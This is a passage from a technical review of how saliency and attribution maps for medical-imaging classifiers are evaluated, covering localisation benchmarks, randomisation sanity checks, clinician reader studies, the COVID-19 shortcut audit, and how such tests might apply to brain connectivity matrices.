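Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, added three criteria to the comparison with outlines. They used two public collections of chest X-rays. One has 10,675 images with pixel-level outlines of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and the other has 14,863 images with boxes around possible pneumonia.

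They tested eight methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad, smoothed Integrated Gradients and XRAI. They did not test LRP. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over several noisy copies of the image, and smoothed Integrated Gradients does the same with Integrated Gradients maps. XRAI divides the image into regions and adds those with the most Integrated Gradients attribution first.

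The researchers set a low and a high standard for localisation, the first criterion. The low standard was a single map, the average of all outlines in the training and validation data, used for every patient. The high standard was a network trained on the outlines, which was a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia.

| AUPRC | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
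| Average outline | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Highest method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on outlines | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI beat the average outline, which contains no information about the individual patient. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average outline, and the other four methods were significantly worse. Pneumonia was marked with boxes, which are easier to match than close outlines of the same finding because they have a simple shape and cover more pixels, so the higher scores for pneumonia do not mean that the maps were better there.

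The trained localisation networks located disease more accurately than the attribution maps, and Arun and colleagues recommend segmentation or detection models for that purpose. This gap is weaker evidence about how faithfully the maps show what the classifier used, because the U-Net learned from thousands of X-rays, with outlines where available, while the classifier learned only whether a pneumothorax was present. A classifier can answer correctly without using the whole area that a radiologist would outline.

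The other three criteria compare maps with each other using the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM combines brightness, contrast and structure, and is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no similarity.

- **Sensitivity to weights.** The researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. A method passed if its final map resembled the original less than maps of two different X-rays resemble each other.
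- **Repeatability.** They trained the same architecture twice and compared the two maps of each image. A method passed the low standard with an SSIM above 0.5.
- **Reproducibility.** They made the same comparison between two architectures, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121.

The table shows on which collections each method passed, with the average outline and an SSIM of 0.5 as the low standards.

| Method | Localisation | Sensitivity to weights | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
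|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated Gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |
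| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |

Every method failed at least one criterion, and Arun and colleagues kept this conclusion in the 2021 journal version. Some results were very close to the threshold. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed the weight-sensitivity test with an SSIM of 0.430, just below the threshold of 0.435, and the plain gradient failed with 0.250, just above its threshold of 0.239. These differences are far smaller than the spread between images, so a pass or fail on this test is weak evidence by itself.

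The repeatability results are clearer. On pneumothorax, the SSIM between maps from two trainings of the same architecture ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, while two U-Nets reached 0.976. On pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.836, above the RetinaNet's 0.802. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that two networks need not use the same parts of an image. A low SSIM may therefore accurately reflect two different solutions, but a radiologist who used these maps to locate the disease would get a different answer after retraining.

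XRAI's results show why good localisation is poor evidence of faithfulness. XRAI matched the outlines best on both collections, but its maps changed too little when the learned weights were replaced with random ones (an SSIM of 0.814 on pneumothorax, above the threshold of 0.631). Its regions follow the structure of the image, which may help it match an outline whatever the network has learned. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients located the boxes better with a random network than with the trained one.

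### Arm radiographs and newer studies

*Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) applied the four criteria to X-rays of arms and hands showing abnormalities such as fractures, arthritis and metal implants. None of the six methods met all four criteria. The IoU between maps from different architectures ranged from 0.250 for SmoothGrad to 0.502 for XRAI, compared with 0.613 for the average radiologist.

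In an earlier conference abstract on the same project, *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms*, three radiologists drew boxes on 638 abnormal test images, and a pixel counted as abnormal if at least two of them included it. The abstract calls the localisation reasonable, with AUCs from 0.755 for Grad-CAM to 0.863 for XRAI. A high AUC is easier to reach than a high AUPRC, because most of an X-ray lies outside the finding and low map values there raise the AUC. In the pneumonia data from Arun and colleagues, the average box, which is the same for every patient, had an AUC of 0.886.

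The two accounts of the arm project report different results for sensitivity to weights. In the abstract, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and smoothed Integrated Gradients passed. In the 2024 paper, the gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and XRAI passed, but smoothed Integrated Gradients failed. The result therefore changed for four of the six methods within one project on one public dataset. Integrated Gradients passed both times here but had failed on both collections of chest X-rays. The overall conclusion is the same in every version, but none of them supports a firm ranking of the methods on this criterion.

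Newer studies report very different scores for Grad-CAM. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91 on 912 CT images, measured against radiologists' outlines of tumours. The few lesions that its maps missed or marked too weakly were typically under 3 mm or had low contrast. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* had a radiologist rate 150 Grad-CAM maps of a 3D network without knowing which method had produced them. The radiologist judged that 37 highlighted the correct slice of the scan and that none pointed to the core of the lesion. Each study evaluated its own new system, but Grad-CAM explained that system in the first study and the competing network in the second. Differences between the networks and scans may also explain much of the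 gap in scores.

Saporta and colleagues released part of their data as CheXlocalize, a public set of 234 X-rays with 885 expert outlines, so that others could make such comparisons on the same data. *MedicalPatchNet* uses it to compare Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM with maps from a classifier designed to be interpretable through its use of image patches. Many studies still rely on ratings, which are easier to collect than outlines but more lenient. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians rated 100 chest X-ray maps, all from correct predictions, and found complete or partial agreement with the expected area in 95% of them. They also saw signs of attention to artefacts in 9%.

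### The network or the method

Saporta and colleagues give three possible causes of a low score. The network may rely on something other than the disease, and the method may show this correctly. The network may use the right area while the method highlights the wrong one. Or both the network and the method may be wrong. In the second case, a hospital could reject a sound classifier because of an inaccurate map.

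Outlines also leave out legitimate evidence. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. Much of the tube may lie outside the outlined pneumothorax, so a map that correctly shows that a network relied on the tube gets a low score.

Comparison with a radiologist's outline measures only a map's plausibility, so a high score is ambiguous too. If a classifier relies on a hospital's metal marker, a faithful map highlights the marker and has an IoU of 0 with the diseased lung, while an unfaithful map could have an IoU of 1.

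Testing several methods on one network removes part of the ambiguity. For pneumothorax, XRAI scored 0.224 and smoothed Integrated Gradients scored 0.024 with the same classifier, so the difference must come from the methods. This still does not show that XRAI is more faithful.

### No outline for a connectivity matrix

Researchers could easily calculate these scores for a connectivity matrix. Suppose an expert named 40 of the 4,005 edges in a 90-region matrix as abnormal, and 10 of them were among the map's top 40. The two lists would contain 70 distinct edges, giving an IoU of 10 / 70, or 0.14. Random lists would share 0.4 edges on average, so an overlap of 10 would be far better than chance.

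The expert's list is hard to obtain because nobody can see the disease in one patient's matrix. Lists from published studies describe average differences between groups, which may not appear in that patient. There is also no human benchmark, because a second group of experts would face the same problem.

Some image studies lack outlines as well. *A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma* reports no overlap scores for this reason, but its researchers plan to have pathologists mark the relevant areas. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* treats its Grad-CAM boxes as approximate. In both cases, experts could draw the missing outlines if they had more time. For matrices, researchers can know the correct answer only if they plant a difference in the data themselves.

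Grad-CAM's advantage over LRP on X-rays does not carry over to connectivity matrices either. Most findings on an X-ray are connected areas, which suit smooth maps. Arun and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's good result on pneumonia boxes partly to its smoothness, and Saporta and colleagues blurred the LRP maps with an 80-pixel filter before measuring overlap. Smoothness does not help on a connectivity matrix, because a map that misses by one cell highlights a different connection.

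The three criteria that compare maps with each other don't require an expert, so researchers can apply them to matrices. They would have to replace SSIM, which compares patterns among neighbouring pixels, so its value would change with the order of the atlas's rows. A correlation between the two maps' edge scores would avoid this problem.

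## Clinical use and studies with human readers

Doctors and researchers use attribution maps to find the abnormality behind a prediction, to audit a classifier before its release, and to propose biomarkers. Overlap with a radiologist's outline only indirectly measures how useful a map is for these purposes, so some researchers have tested how people use the maps.

In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (2026), doctors described working with software that sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal before a radiologist reviews them. They found its heat map useful for locating single abnormalities. But the software favoured sensitivity and tended to flag too much as abnormal, so some doctors preferred to wait for the radiologist's report. A doctor who uses the map to locate an abnormality then judges the highlighted area of the X-ray directly, so the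 map can be useful even if it does not faithfully show what the classifier relied on.

An auditor needs a faithful map, because the question is what the classifier relied on. The best-known case, which concerns COVID-19, is described below.

Researchers who propose biomarkers treat the map itself as a finding about the disease, so an error in the map becomes a false claim about the disease. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (Bhati, Nahata and colleagues, 2026) lists LRP studies of Alzheimer's disease, multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease and brain age. An example from functional connectivity is the autism map by Leming and colleagues, in which connections of the right caudate nucleus stood out.

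### How often researchers use and test the maps

Grad-CAM is used far more often than LRP. Bhati and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of three-dimensional scans, more than half of them MRI. Grad-CAM and related methods appeared in 21 studies (65.6%) and LRP in five (15.6%). Only four studies (12.5%) tested their maps quantitatively. Two of these altered the highlighted voxels and measured the effect on the prediction, one measured localisation, and one checked whether the map's values added up to the class score.

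Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Grad-CAM appeared in 20 and standard LRP in two. Thirty-three studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and only six explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions.

The two reviews above selected studies that used explanations, so their percentages do not describe medical classifiers in general. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (2026) found Grad-CAM in 31 of 127 studies. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found an explanation method of any kind in 40 of 213 studies.

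### Auditing COVID-19 classifiers

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee noticed that many of these groups had taken their positive and negative images from different sources (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). With such data, any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of a marker, predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

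DeGrave and colleagues trained similar networks on two datasets. The table gives the size of each collection before they removed unsuitable images, such as side views.

| | Images with COVID-19 | Images without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408, from publications and websites | 112,120, from one US hospital |
| Dataset II | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

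The networks did well on new images from their own sources. Those trained on Dataset I lost half their performance on Dataset II, and those trained on Dataset II also did poorly on Dataset I. Simpler models had the same problem. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

This loss suggested that the networks used shortcuts, but it did not identify them. The researchers therefore computed maps with Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many reference images, in this case X-rays without COVID-19 from the training data. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted laterality markers, which show the patient's left or right side, and arrows from published figures. Others highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, where radiologists do not usually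 look for COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues then checked these suspicions by changing the images:

- **Swapped markers.** They exchanged the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the first score as much, and only four raised the second as much.
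- **Moved shoulders.** Shoulders tended to be higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners raised the log odds by 6.57. Only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.
- **Generated images.** They trained generative networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also changed markers and image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

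Testing accuracy at another hospital would not have been a sufficient check, because a classifier keeps some of its accuracy there if it uses a shortcut present in both datasets. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

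The maps helped identify what to test. The swaps then measured the effect on the score directly, so the conclusion about the markers does not depend on the maps being faithful. The procedure can still miss a shortcut that the maps do not show or that nobody recognises.

A heatmap's resolution affects what an auditor can notice. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024), both Grad-CAM and finer gradient maps highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. The finer maps also showed heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations, which an auditor who relied on Grad-CAM's coarser maps could have overlooked.

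### Accuracy with a map and with the prediction alone

To measure the value of a map, a reader study must compare the prediction and map together with the prediction alone, so that the prediction's benefit is not attributed to the map. Ud Din and colleagues summarise a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans, first unaided, then with a prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that surgeons made after seeing the explanations were wrong.

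The review reports a positive effect on decisions in 23 of 34 studies. It counts this study among the 23, although 5.2 of the 6.0 percentage points of improvement came from the prediction, so the count overstates the evidence for the maps themselves.

Reading order can also make the map look more helpful than it is. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% and read about 25% faster with Grad-CAM. They had already seen each scan without the map, so familiarity may explain part of both gains.

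In *Fool Me Once*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by showing each participant each chest X-ray only once. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students trained in reading X-rays, but most were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays in four sets of 20, in random order. One set came with only the model's prediction, and the others added a Grad-CAM map, a written explanation, or both. The predictions were correct 70% of the time.

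Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Participants took 39.6 seconds per X-ray with the map and 36.0 seconds without an explanation. The table compares this result with three others from the review by Ud Din and colleagues.

| Readers | Task | Effect of the map compared with the prediction alone |
|---|---|---|
| 85 doctors and students | Chest X-rays | No significant difference |
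| 35 neurosurgeons | Brain MRI | 0.8 points higher, not significant |
| 16 orthopaedists | Orthopaedic diagnosis | No improvement |
| 28 clinicians | Breast cancer | Lower accuracy as the explanations became more detailed |

Ud Din and colleagues also describe a trial in routine care, in which 45 emergency physicians received COVID-19 predictions with Grad-CAM maps. The physicians did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. However, another study in the review reported better diagnoses in clinical practice across three centres.

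There is much less evidence on LRP. In the largest study in the review, 118 people saw LRP maps, maps from another attribution method, or counterfactual images, which show how an image would have to change to reverse the prediction. Those who saw the counterfactual images scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not experts, and these measures do not show whether a doctor would diagnose more accurately.

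### Accepting wrong predictions

Doctors often accept wrong predictions even without a heatmap. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested category. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions came from a simulated system, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

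False software marks on a scan can mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without software marks. When the marks were false alarms, the share of readings rated unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. The study tested detection marks rather than attribution maps, but both direct a reader to a particular place.

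*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) gave participants a heatmap and a yes-or-no decision on radiographs. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. Because these figures combine both kinds of feedback, they do not show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the heatmap.

Kayser and colleagues provide more direct evidence by having three radiologists rate how clinically correct each explanation was. With these ratings, the researchers could distinguish errors in the map from errors in the prediction.

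| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Map more clinically correct** | Encourages the reader to accept a right answer | Encourages the reader to accept a wrong answer |
| **Map less clinically correct** | Encourages the reader to reject a right answer | Helps the reader notice the error |

When only one of the map and the prediction was correct, readers' accuracy with the map fell by 4.9%. A good-looking map can therefore make readers more likely to accept a wrong prediction, while a poor one can make them more wary. Making maps faithful to the model would not be enough to solve this problem, because a faithful map could highlight a hospital marker and lead a sensible doctor to reject a correct diagnosis of pneumonia.

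Written explanations misled participants more than maps did. When the model's prediction was wrong, participants were 6.2% less accurate with text alone than with maps alone. They still ranked text highest and maps lowest, and they thought the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier. Preference ratings are therefore poor evidence that an explanation helps.

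A smaller study, *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), offers some evidence that explanations could help. A wrong prediction lowered participants' confidence by 0.154 with an explanation and by 0.056 without one, but the standard errors were large, so the difference could be due to chance.

In the largest experiment cited in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, which covered 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, even though the researchers had designed the heatmaps by hand. An eye-tracking study found that physicians did not look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe. Of the six studies in the review that explicitly tested safety, two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The two that found a benefit explained the advice with similar cases or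 with arguments for and against a diagnosis, instead of ordinary heatmaps.

### A prediction can change without its map

A doctor can use a map to notice an error only if the map changes when the prediction does. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested this by making subtle changes to images. They used the prediction-saliency correlation (PSC), which relates changes in the prediction to changes in the map, to assess sensitivity (whether the map changes when the prediction does) and robustness (whether the map stays stable when the prediction does).

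Researchers tested seven common saliency methods on 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain MRI images. On the X-rays, the highest prediction-saliency correlation (PSC) was 0.25 for sensitivity (95% confidence interval 0.12–0.38) and 0.12 for robustness (0.0–0.25). They also reduced the AUC of a commercial vendor's prototype by 8.6% without affecting the saliency map, so a doctor would have seen the same explanation for a less reliable prediction.

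Two radiologists also examined 270 pairs of X-rays and identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time. A doctor therefore could not have relied on either the image or the map for a warning. Zhang and colleagues made these changes deliberately, so the experiment shows a weakness but does not measure how often it causes errors in hospitals.

### Can a map justify a diagnosis?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the network's output, but not which feature in that part mattered. A highlighted area on a lung may contain a shadow, part of a rib and image texture, and the doctor has to guess which of them the network used. People tend to assume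 it was the feature they would have used themselves.

Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers audit a model. To make models safe, they recommend "rigorous internal and external validation". *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes this passage when questioning whether healthcare needs explanations.

The COVID-19 audit is one answer to this argument. DeGrave and colleagues had shown a year earlier that a shortcut can survive validation at a new hospital, and they called explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use. Their finding supports using maps to audit a classifier, which Ghassemi and colleagues also accept, but not to justify one patient's diagnosis. In *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues (2026) defend using explanations more widely, arguing that they let clinicians check predictions against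 medical knowledge and that the reasons they provide reduce legal risk.

The reader studies mostly support Ghassemi and colleagues' view of heatmaps. Other kinds of explanation may still help, since similar cases and opposing arguments improved decisions in two small studies, with 16 and 10 clinicians. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) recommends treating explanations as information for a decision rather than as proof that a model is safe.

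As of late 2026, neither US nor EU law specifically requires an attribution map for a medical device. US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so image classifiers must meet the requirements for devices. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires evidence of safety and performance, along with instructions for use. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but this requirement does not yet apply to medical devices. A manufacturer could meet it without an attribution map, for example by documenting the system's accuracy and known limits.

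### What a reader could do with a connectivity map

Ud Din and colleagues do not include connectivity matrices in their list of imaging types. The closest comparison is a pathology classifier that predicts a genetic mutation from a tissue image. *Decoding pathology* notes that saliency maps are hard to evaluate when the predicted class has no known typical visible change, and that pathologists' expectations can bias their judgement. A neurologist with a connectivity map has the same difficulty and also has no tissue image to inspect.

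If the map highlights the edge between the left hippocampus and the right precuneus, the neurologist can look up the correlation, say 0.21, and compare it with the range in healthy people of the same age. This shows whether the value is unusual, but a single edge is too noisy to confirm a diagnosis. The neurologist can also check the signals of the two regions for head motion or poor image quality. If either is present, the map may have helped to find a fault in the scan rather than a sign of disease.

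The warning effect that Kayser and colleagues found would be much weaker for connectivity matrices. Their participants could reject a prediction when the map highlighted an implausible part of the X-ray. Published studies link many different brain connections to the same disorder, so few connections are clearly implausible, and a neurologist could probably find a reason to accept almost any map.

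An auditor could do more, because the swap test does not require anyone to see the disease. The auditor would swap the highlighted edges between a patient and a control, then compare the effect with that of swapping random sets of the same size. The auditor would also need to check that a real brain could produce each altered matrix. A large effect would show that the classifier uses these edges, but not why they differ between the groups.

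The auditor would need to measure possible shortcuts separately to find the reason. For head motion, this means checking whether the highlighted edges vary with recorded motion among people with the same diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues could discover an unexpected marker by looking at a map, but the auditor of a connectivity classifier has to suspect motion, scanner type or medication beforehand and have a record of it. Testing at a second hospital would not reliably reveal a motion shortcut, because patients may move more than controls there too.

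The PSC can also be applied to connectivity matrices, because it compares changes in numbers rather than positions in an image. Researchers could add small amounts of noise to the regions' time series, recompute the matrix, and measure whether the score and the map change together.

Another option is a reader study in which neurologists judge predictions without a map, with the patient's own map, and with a map from a different patient. If the two maps had the same effect on their decisions, the neurologists would be responding to the presence of a map rather than to its content.

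## Randomised models, retrained models and repeat scans

Researchers can test an attribution map without a correct map to compare it with, by altering the network or the scan and seeing whether the map changes. The map should change if they replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, but stay roughly the same if they retrain the network or scan the same person again.

### Random weights

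A network's knowledge is in its weights, so a map that looks the same when the weights are random cannot show what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into the model randomisation test:

1. The researchers compute the map of an image with the trained network.
2. They replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and compute the map again.
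3. They move towards the input, randomising one more layer or block of layers each time, until no trained weights are left.
4. They measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Their largest experiment used Inception v3, a network trained on photographs, which they randomised in 17 blocks. Their similarity measures included SSIM and the Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by score and correlates the ranks. This correlation is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

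The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same. In a medical example, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights.

Guided backpropagation behaves much like an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues show why using a network with one convolutional layer. The derivative at a pixel depends on which neurons around it are active, and this pattern differs between an object's border and a uniform area. Even random filters therefore trace outlines, and an outline of a bone looks like a sensible explanation.

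Grad-CAM passed the test less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. On the photographs, its SSIM values stayed near the top of the range, as did those of guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may keep SSIM high even when the highlighted area moves.

### Random labels

In the label randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. They trained a network until it got more than 95% of these labels right, which it could do only by memorising the images. On new images it did no better than chance. They then compared its maps of test images with those of a normally trained network.

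| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more scattered |
| Gradient × input, *Integrated Gradients* | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but still covers most of the digit |

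According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), when a model has been trained on random labels, an explanation method should not highlight the parts of the input that matter for the original task. That standard is too strict for handwritten digits because their background is blank. A network that memorises the images still has to use the pen strokes, and a faithful map would show them.

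The choice of images affects the weight test too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network, so it passed the test on these images. The plain gradient also passed.

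### Signs and sizes

The result for gradient × input depends on whether the researcher keeps the signs of the scores. On the photographs, the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers. The correlation of the absolute values stayed high because the map multiplies the gradient by the input, which randomisation doesn't change.

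A person with four edges shows the effect:

| Edge | Correlation | Slope, trained | Map, trained | Slope, random | Map, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2 | 1.60 | −1 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −1 | −0.40 | −1 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −1 | −0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

Both maps rank the edges 1, 2, 3, 4 by absolute value, so their rank correlation is 1. The correlation is −0.2 when the signs are kept. A researcher who publishes the strongest edges regardless of sign would name the same edges for the trained and the random network, and these would be the strongest correlations in the matrix.

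*Integrated Gradients* with an all-zero reference and the basic LRP rule have the same weakness because both multiply by the input. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), an LRP map of a bird still showed the bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT and other methods that leave backpropagation unmodified do respond to random weights. For *Integrated Gradients*, the rank correlation was near zero once the last layer was randomised.

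### Why noisy maps do well

A method that outputs fresh random numbers every time would pass the model randomisation test with an almost perfect score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a version of this for SSIM. Part of the SSIM formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For unrelated noise the covariance is about zero, so SSIM is close to zero as well. Measurements that Adebayo and colleagues made to calibrate their test agree with this: the similarity between a gradient map and pure noise was below 0.002 on all four of their measures.

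A low similarity can therefore mean that the map depends on the weights or that it is mostly noise. In deep ReLU networks, the gradient varies so erratically from pixel to pixel that it resembles noise, which gives the plain gradient an unfair advantage in this test. Binder and colleagues noticed the problem because another test gave conflicting results. When they blurred the highest-scored patches of photographs and measured how much the prediction fell, guided backpropagation and several LRP rules did better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients.

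Binder and colleagues also object to the order of randomisation. While only the later layers are random, the earlier ones still determine what reaches them. If the first layer of a connectivity classifier ignores an edge, later layers cannot use it, so a faithful map gives that edge zero both before and after they are randomised. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Their theorem covers two equally large groups of neurons that feed a randomised layer. If every activation in one group is at least five times as high as any in the other, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one.

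Randomising a layer barely changes the output of some networks. ResNet, for example, has skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a 34-layer ResNet, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, and the LRP maps stayed nearly the same. Maps that changed a great deal would have been less faithful to the network.

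Several of these researchers, including Binder, had also developed LRP, which does badly in the test. Their proof about noise holds whether or not it favours their own method, but their argument about the remaining layers applies only to partly randomised networks. It does not answer the criticism of guided backpropagation, whose maps persisted even with completely random weights, or of the z⁺ rule, for which Sixt and colleagues proved that the later layers lose their influence on the map.

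In the 2022 preprint of the paper, Binder, Weber and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map, not to rank the methods that pass. Ranking could do harm if researchers tune a method on the test, because they might end up selecting the noisiest settings.

### Repaired versions of the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) collects several corrections to the test: keeping the signs of the scores, dividing each map by its typical score size instead of stretching it between its minimum and maximum, and randomising from the input upwards or across the whole network at once. The paper also proposes two new versions of the test.

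*Smooth MPRT* (MPRT stands for model parameter randomisation test) averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which removes much of the noise. Averaging made gradient maps considerably more similar before and after randomisation, but hardly changed the similarity for guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another. By this measure, noise explains a small part of the differences that Adebayo and colleagues found.

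*Efficient MPRT* compares the entropy of two maps instead of comparing their scores position by position. It sorts each map's scores into bins and computes the entropy as −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The result is the relative increase in entropy once all weights are random. For example, if 90% of a trained network's edge scores fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If random weights spread the scores evenly over the two bins, the entropy is 0.69, an increase of 113%. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods this way, and none was best on every task.

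Entropy ignores the arrangement of the scores, so a researcher can compute it for a connectivity matrix in any row order. For the same reason, it does not show which edges have the high scores, which is what connectivity researchers most want to know. If random weights moved every high score to a different edge but left the distribution of scores unchanged, entropy would not increase, and the map would seem not to have responded.

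### Running the test on a matrix

For connectivity matrices, the rank correlation of the signed scores over the distinct edges can replace SSIM. The rank correlation of absolute scores can be badly misleading for structural matrices, because gradient × input gives every absent connection a score of zero whatever the model's weights are.

Suppose 3,000 of a person's 4,005 edges are zero. The trained and the random network then agree on those edges automatically. Even if they rank the other 1,005 in unrelated orders, the Spearman correlation of the absolute scores is about 0.97. If the scores keep their signs, the zeros lie between the positive and the negative scores, and the correlation is close to zero. Another solution is to compare only that person's nonzero edges.

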